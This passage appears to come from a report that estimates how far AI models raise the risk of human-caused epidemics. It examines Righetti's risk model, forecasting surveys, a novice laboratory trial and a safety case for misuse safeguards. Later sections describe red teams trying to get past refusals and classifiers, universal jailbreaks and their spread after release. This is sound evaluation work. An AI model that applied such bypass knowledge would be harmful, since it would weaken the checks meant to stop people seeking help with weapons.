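Righetti next supposes that a future AI model crosses a capability threshold with two parts. First, a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza-like virus within three months. Second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average score of at least 7 ("satisfactory") out of 9. In an earlier study at RAND, a research organisation, teams using only the internet averaged 3.5.

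The trial would have 100 participants. One group would use the best available AI models, in versions that don't refuse dangerous questions, and the other would have the internet and AI models roughly as good as those of 2023. With 50 people in each group, an 11% success rate means five or six people and 1% means one at most, so chance could explain much of the gap. Righetti also assumes that a second team replicates the result.

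The table shows his changes to the parameters and what they imply. Each arrow runs from today's value to the value with AI before any safeguards. E is 20% throughout.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
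| People able to carry out the attack | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

Adding up the last row gives a yearly chance of 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI. Today, people with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. With AI, STEM graduates account for 60% of the risk.

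Righetti's summary table labels O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of how the table above uses it. The label is wrong, because in the chapter on the parameter he defines O as a success rate and multiplies it by the number of people who succeed in the laboratory. His instructions to reviewers also describe O as the chance of not being caught. If the label were right, the chance of an epidemic with AI would be 2.7%, not the roughly 1.0% he published.

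Righetti keeps O the same in the AI scenario, assuming that two opposing effects roughly cancel. Help with attack plans, which half of the threshold concerns, should raise O. But the graduates who get through the laboratory stage only because of AI would be less exceptional than those who manage it alone today, which should lower it. For a model that passed only the laboratory part of the threshold, O would have to fall, lowering the estimated risk.

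The trial would measure only one change in the table, the rise in STEM graduates' laboratory success. That change alone raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%. The other two-thirds of the increase comes from assuming that AI would also help people with doctorates and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if they were more likely to succeed. Without the assumption that more people would try, the yearly chance would be 0.69% instead of 1.14%.

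The National Research Council objected that terrorists' choices in the government's bioterrorism assessment did not respond to circumstances. Righetti's model partly addresses this objection by letting R rise when attackers' odds of success improve, but he doubles R by hand. He suggests that later work could link L and R formally.

Even the one measured change may not apply directly to real attackers. Participants in the trial would have a financial incentive to succeed and three months to do it, whereas Righetti estimates that only a third of attackers who put in one month would go on to three. A gain of 10 percentage points in the trial might therefore mean a gain closer to 3 points among real attackers, plus whatever AI adds for the few who continue longer.

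### Medians, means and the price of a life

Righetti's published results come from 100,000 rounds of Monte Carlo simulation, and they differ from the results of multiplying his point values:

| | Product of point values | Published median (90% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.14% | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
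| Deaths per year, today | 4,100 | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The gap in deaths arises mainly because his point value for D, 2.5 million, is closer to a mean than to a median. A log-normal distribution with 5% of its probability below 100,000 deaths and 5% above 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so multiplying by 2.5 million gives a result well above the simulation's median.

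Adding the three groups together has the opposite effect. The groups' median chances of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three together is about 1%. Each group's chance is usually close to its median but occasionally far higher. With three groups, at least one is more likely to be far above its median in any given round, which raises the median of the total.

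Righetti's figures of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths" are medians, but expected harm is a mean. If the simulated results follow a log-normal curve, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 a year to nearly 60,000, rather than from 2,000 to 14,000. The exact figures depend on the shape of the upper tail, and there is little evidence about it, as with the control rods in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

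The estimated damage in dollars also depends on whether medians or means are used. Righetti subtracts the median of 2,000 deaths from the median of 14,000 and values the 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million each, a figure the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis. The result is about $100 billion a year, which in his view is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Using the means would give more than $400 billion. But most of the victims would live outside the United States, and a value of $3 million per life, which he mentions as a possible global figure, would reduce his $100 billion to $36 billion. His main estimate excludes lost economic output, which he calculates would add only about $0.6 million per death.

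### What drives the range

The interval for deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a factor of about 250. Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty in the baseline to how many people with doctorates would try (R) and how many people a severe epidemic would kill (D). His ranges for R and D each span a factor of 100, while those for E and the number of STEM graduates each span a factor of four.

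Better laboratory trials would therefore narrow the final estimate less than one might hope, because they would reduce the uncertainty about L but not about R or D. Righetti thinks governments have the best chance of reducing the uncertainty about R, because they hold unpublished information about plots.

He also varied the parameters for STEM graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only the share who try to one per million left it below 33,000. Raising both took the median above 100,000.

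In a second scenario, Righetti assumed that AI also helps to identify a dangerous virus, so he raised E to 30% and D to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only a little further, to 1.3%, but deaths reached 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic would be worse.

### The review by experts and superforecasters

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose the experts partly for their differing published views. Each reviewer read a draft, gave ranges for every parameter, saw what the model implied and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. They could revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone else's.

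| Median estimate | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, today | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasons before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. He acknowledges that this could have anchored them. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents had not seen his figures, and their medians were higher, but they were also counting epidemics caused by laboratory accidents.

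Reviewers disagreed far more than one would guess from the medians. For some parameters, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. Four reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, partly because such people tend to be better off, while two thought they were more likely to. One objected that someone good at the science might be terrible at avoiding detection, which would undermine Righetti's reason for raising O.

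Several experts also thought that a trained biologist would cause a much deadlier epidemic than a novice, whereas Righetti uses the same E and D for all three groups. If they are right, his model exaggerates the effect of AI, because most of the attackers whom AI adds are novices. The experts' median estimates fit this view. They expected AI to triple the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but to raise deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000.

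### Two disputes about the evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. It found four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks. The earliest involved about a dozen students and had no comparison group using the internet alone. RAND's study of 45 people and OpenAI's study of 100 each had one, and neither found a statistically significant improvement. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail to judge whether it was significant.

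Peppin and colleagues also argue that an attacker who has the information would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Righetti's median estimate is 89,000, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000.

In his model, this dispute is about how far AI raises L and O. If AI raises neither, and people don't become more willing to try, the yearly chance of an epidemic stays at 0.15%. That is consistent with his estimate of 1.0%, which applies only if an AI model crosses the threshold. Peppin and colleagues were asking whether existing models had come close to it. They also called for studies of the whole chain from information to harm, which Righetti later attempted.

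Their evidence also has limits. A small study can miss a real effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule one out. The studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, and none of them tested whether people could do the laboratory work, though a trial published in 2026 did.

The other dispute concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and supervision and find hard to put into words. Some specialists Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out standard procedures, even under supervision. Others pointed out that many of the case studies behind this argument date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that techniques have become simpler since then. And AI models could already answer questions that virologists had written to be obscure to anyone outside their field.

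In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge to stop attackers. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about making a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated people towards biological weapons.

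Brent and McKelvey tested only the guidance, and a novice may still fail to follow accurate guidance. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work without a teacher. But L is a rate, and one success can't show how many others would have failed. The man in that case may also have been one of the unusually persistent attackers who already account for most of the expected successes among novices.

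If Brent and McKelvey are right, L is too low, but the effect of AI depends on whether the value without AI or the value with AI is too low. Written instructions may be enough even without AI, and then today's value is too low. If 11% of STEM graduates could already succeed, the baseline chance of an epidemic would be about 0.47% a year. A further 10 percentage points from AI would then nearly double the graduates' success rate, instead of multiplying it by eleven as it would from a starting rate of 1%. Alternatively, AI may be what turns tacit knowledge into usable instructions, and then the baseline is about right and the uplift is large.

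A laboratory trial with a control group can help separate these possibilities. If many people succeed without AI, tacit knowledge was not much of a barrier, and a developer could argue that its model adds little marginal risk even though the total risk is high. If many succeed only with AI, the model is removing the barrier, and safeguards on it would prevent much more harm.

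## Expert and superforecaster estimates of epidemic risk

Righetti multiplied six parameters to get the yearly chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability directly (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). Righetti drew on this survey, so the two estimates aren't independent.

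### The forecasts for 2028

Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Both laboratory accidents and attacks counted, including attacks by people other than the lone individuals in Righetti's model. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a news report carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

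The median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 0.3%. Respondents then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each supposing that AI models had reached some capability by the first quarter of 2026. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that leading specialists averaged 22% on the parts they took. The median expert thought that if a model matched the best team, the chance of an epidemic would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. Estimates rose by similar amounts in some of the other scenarios, and the superforecasters' answers were close to the experts'.

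The median respondent did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the study, adds that models had probably reached a second of the thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

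Respondents also considered a future in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic in that case at 1.25%, or 0.4% if two measures were in force. The first was keeping the leading AI models' weights private and protecting the models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. The second was a requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

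The experts therefore expected the two measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A developer can't attribute all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because it controls neither its competitors' models nor the sale of DNA. Governments have made some progress on regulating DNA sales. In November 2026 Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

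### What a conditional forecast measures

The median forecast was higher for a model that passes a written test (1.5%) than for a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza (1.25%). That seems odd, because the second situation sounds far more dangerous. The gap is small enough to be noise, but respondents may also have treated the test result as a sign of much more than the test measures.

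When they answered, most of them thought that a model would need at least five more years to match the virologists. If one did so by early 2026, AI was advancing much faster than they had expected, and it would probably be better at many other things too, as well as cheaper and more widely used. A forecast of the form "if models score X" includes the effect of all this. An invented example with two possible futures shows how large that effect can be:

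| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this future | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a model passes the test by early 2026 | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of an epidemic in 2028 | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Within each future, the chance of an epidemic is the same whether or not a model passes, so passing does not itself affect the risk. But someone who learns that a model has passed should raise the probability of fast progress from 10% to 64%, and the overall chance of an epidemic from a baseline of 0.3% to 0.84%. Withholding that model would not prevent any epidemics, even though the conditional forecast is almost three times the baseline.

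A conditional forecast could also understate the harm done by the capability itself, because fast progress might bring better vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks.

This correlation can be useful for a capability threshold, because the developer wants a test result that indicates a range of abilities. However, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% does not measure the harm that one developer could prevent by withholding one model.

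A later survey gives another reason for caution. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that after o3 had matched the virologists, the institute asked 77 people about nearly the same event in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although the first panel had raised its estimate to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the virologists. The panels had different members, and some people in the second may not have known about the test result. Even so, the result seems to have raised estimates more when it was hypothetical than after it had happened.

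The respondents' estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Those values differ by a factor of 200, so choosing whom to believe affects the estimate far more than the fivefold increase in the first survey does.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has since tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Righetti was one of the senior authors.

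The participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had already had four hours of training in using such models. The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

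| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance. On the cell task, the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders, and that was one of many comparisons. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached that step.

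Nine successes are too few to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a small hindrance or a substantial benefit. This estimate also deserves less weight than the main comparison, because the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had finished.

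The trial is more informative about large effects. A rough 95% interval calculated from the counts for the difference on the core tasks is from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The laboratory half of Righetti's capability threshold requires a 10-point gain. The trial used different people and simpler tasks, but its result suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of that threshold.

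The study by Hong and colleagues doesn't give a value for laboratory success in Righetti's model. They supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. They also left out trained biologists, who account for about three-quarters of today's risk in that model and may be better at spotting a wrong answer.

The result also weakens the link between the virology test and real attacks by novices. Participants could use a model that had matched leading virologists on that test, yet it gave them no clear advantage in the lab. Part of the reason may be that beginners can't get a model's best answers out of it. The Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI help scored 28% on the virology test, while the latest models scored 55–61% on their own, although the novices may have used weaker models. In the trial, people who used AI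 more did no better on the cell task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### Who predicted the trial best

Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates before anyone knew the results:

| Median forecast for the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
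| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how often the novices and the AI would succeed. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. The groups were small, but when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same ranking appeared more than 75% of the time.

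*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) mentions that experienced forecasters on the website Metaculus appear to have beaten specialists in disease modelling on several questions.

For uplift, however, the ratio between the trial groups' success rates also matters, and the virologists forecast it most accurately. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis put the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, though with wide uncertainty. An assessor might therefore prefer the superforecasters for the baseline and the virologists for the uplift, but a single trial is weak evidence for preferring any group of forecasters.

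The two surveys erred in opposite directions. Respondents to the first expected models to pass the virology test at least five years later than they did, while respondents to the second greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. A developer that had relied on these forecasts would have been surprised by both results.

### How the trial changed the 2028 forecasts

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers also moved closer together, but people who have read one another's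 forecasts may converge without becoming more accurate.

That is a modest change, given that the median forecast for the AI group had been five times too high. Another set of questions helps to explain it. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Success rate with AI in the imagined trial | Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
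| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

If 5% of people succeeded with the internet alone, the middle row would be a fivefold uplift, which respondents associated with roughly a doubling of the outbreak risk. The three points lie close to a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% when extended to a success rate of zero. Respondents thus seem to have attributed about two-thirds of the original 0.3% to things that novices' laboratory skills don't affect, such as accidents, states and trained biologists. A trial of novices could hardly have changed that part of the estimate.

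These are conditional forecasts too. A model that gave novices a fivefold uplift would probably help experts as well, and respondents may have included that in their answers. If they did, the effect of helping novices alone would be less than a doubling.

### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and whether the result still holds depends largely on why they helped so little. More accurate models could help novices more if the problem was wrong advice, but may not make much difference if the novices lacked manual skill.

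Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that manual skill matters, because even moving small amounts of liquid accurately takes practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it.

The trial offers some support for the reply. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often recommended the wrong materials for it. Joe Torres, a senior author, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

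Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent errors in the advice from mid-2025 and much more accurate advice from 2026 models. At least one obstacle in the trial, inaccurate advice, is therefore smaller now. It is unknown how many more novices would finish, because a person can still fail with correct instructions.

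Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The uplift on computer-based tasks is already large. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the o3 case shows that such a result may be a poor predictor of performance in the laboratory.

Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection ran a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with another model, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither gives novices material uplift. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

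After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents expected that if the trial were repeated, the success rate with AI would be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and many people in this field had already underestimated how fast models would improve on the virology test. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 therefore can't use the 2025 trial, or forecasts based on it, to show that its model gives no uplift. It can reuse the trial's design and use the success rate without AI as a baseline.

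### A panel that put catastrophe at 21%

Other experts have given much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. The study divided AI risk into 24 areas, from discrimination to weapons, and the experts estimated how severe the harm from each would be over the next five years if nobody took further measures. In 18 of the 24 areas, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10%. For weapons and cyberattacks it was 21% (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%).

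Set beside the forecasts of epidemics, the 21% looks like a violent disagreement, but much of the gap comes from the questions. The table adds results from a 2022 forecasting tournament, as given in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023):

| Source | Event | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% (experts' median) |
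| *The Returns to Science* | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.25% (superforecasters) |
| *The Returns to Science* | Any other pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.5% (superforecasters), 1% (experts) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | Five years to 2030 | 21% (experts' mean) |

The difference in time span explains only part of the gap. A risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, which is about a fourteenth of 21%.

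The definition of the event probably matters more. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used, a million deaths would be worth almost $9 trillion, so the financial threshold is nearly 90 times lower than the one for deaths. An expensive cyberattack could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Parry and colleagues also counted either deaths or financial losses, but their thresholds of 100,000 deaths and $1 trillion are roughly equivalent at that value. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, and raised it when a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

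Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the epidemic surveys report medians. A minority of high answers can raise a mean well above the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers about existential risk from AI in which the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The form of the question may have raised the answers further. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Psychologists have found that unsure people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they are given, and an even split would put 20% on the catastrophic level.

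The choice of experts may also affect the estimates. Some members of the panel had nominated themselves, and everyone rated only the areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each area. People who specialise in a danger may know more about it, but may also have chosen the field because it worried them. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave a 5% chance that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, while superforecasters gave 1.7%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' probabilities may match actual frequencies less closely than those of practised forecasters, but they preferred specialists because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart.

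That makes sense for ranking the risks, which was the purpose of the study. But Saeri and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and that even with pragmatic safety measures the figure for weapons and cyberattacks would still be 12%. This argument holds only if the percentages are realistic probabilities, and they say the figures summarise what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies. They also warn against calculating a combined probability from the estimates, because the 18 risks are probably correlated and they never asked for a combined probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%.

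## An estimate of what misuse safeguards achieve

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a combined estimate for AI safeguards and DNA screening, but a developer preparing a release needs to know how much its own safeguards reduce the risk. Usually the developer has only the results of tests in which people tried to bypass the safeguards, and it is hard to tell from those results how many attacks the safeguards would prevent.

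Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through how an imaginary developer could show that its safeguards keep expected harm below a limit set before release. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The developer already knows that its model would give dangerous help without safeguards, so it can't argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case.

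The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

### Measuring the effort

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent the stages of an attack. Testers, known as a red team, then try to get answers from the model with its safeguards on. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the one the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

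Constant bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. A tester who would have been banned keeps the account, but the developer adds a second team's estimate of the time needed to get a new one. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the period of the test.

The estimate is only useful if the testers are at least as good as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them a bonus for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers are allowed to start with the easiest requests, whereas an attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. The staff who build the safeguards never see the test requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Most of these choices tend to make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than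 making them look stronger.

### From effort to expected harm

Specialists estimate how many attempts people make each year, how much damage a success causes, how long attackers persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is then

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers.

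Safeguards change *p(t)* by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker would need 30 days to make some number of requests and use the answers, and the safeguards add another 60 days. After 90 days, the attacker has got as far as they would have in 30 days without safeguards.

Take an invented case with ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, in which safeguards triple the time needed in this way:

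| Attackers give up after | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with AI, no safeguards | Success with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| Expected harm per year | | $13 million | $76 million | $18 million |

The model would add $63 million a year of risk without safeguards and $5 million with them. If the developer has set a limit of $10 million on the increase, it can release the model with safeguards. The residual risk is $18 million a year, but $13 million of that would exist without the model. A count of successful jailbreaks would not show how much risk the model adds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that safety evaluations should measure uplift.

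The published formula for the baseline contains the success curve for AI without safeguards. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be above zero. If safeguards are very strong, even the corrected formula gives attackers a lower chance of success than they would have without AI, because it assumes they keep struggling with the safeguards. Real attackers could give up on the model and carry on without it, so an assessor should not let their estimated chance of success fall below the level without AI.

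Righetti estimated that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. If so, safeguards that triple the effort would leave about a third of the successful attacks, and leaving only one in a hundred would take a hundredfold increase in effort. Small delays therefore do little to bring a threat that is far above the limit back below it.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The testing improves the estimate of one input, how much time safeguards add to an attack. Estimates of the number of attempts and the damage per success still rely on the kind of judgement on which Righetti's reviewers disagreed widely. Using cautious values can allow for this uncertainty, but Clymer and colleagues worry that overcautious estimates would burden companies and raise false alarms.

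### Monitoring and response after release

Far more people try to get past safeguards once a model is public, and they can share what they find. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends estimating risk continuously during deployment. In the paper's example, the red team keeps working after release, watches for jailbreaks that other people publish or sell, and includes them in the risk estimate. The developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

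To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer every question as if it had no safeguards. Attackers in the simulation start at random times, and those already partway through an attempt speed up when the jailbreak appears. They still have months of other work to do, so with the example's parameters the yearly risk took three months to cross the limit, which would leave a developer that responds within one month two months to spare.

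The month starts only when the developer notices the problem. If a jailbreak circulated privately for ten weeks first, the response would come too late. The simulation also keeps the number of attempts constant, although news of a working jailbreak might attract more attackers. If someone could cause serious harm within days, or with only a few answers, a one-month response would not prevent it. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

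### What tests without a failure can prove

Suppose the testers never get a harmful answer. If each test has probability *p* of failure, the chance that *n* independent tests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million comparable attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

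The true rate could be far below the upper bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound is zero when nobody has seen a failure. But a rate near the upper bound would matter, because attackers can try again. Someone who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.03% chance of success, would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

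The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If 100 testers make 100 attempts each, but each tester only tries variations on one idea, the evidence may be worth closer to 100 tests than 10,000. The upper bound would then be about 3% instead of 0.03%. Even a model's repeated answers to one prompt are not always independent, according to *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025).

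In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind about a model's failure rate. If the rate could be either 1% or 0.5%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate could be either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Benchmarks of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which may be the ones that matter for catastrophic misuse.

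A few skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a benchmark. Suppose a team would defeat weak safeguards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguards are strong rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the team would also defeat strong safeguards 85% of the time, its failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The team's success rates here are illustrative, and a developer would rarely know the real ones, but the calculation supports Clymer and colleagues' decision to measure skilled people's effort instead of counting failed prompts.

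### Forecasting failures too rare to see

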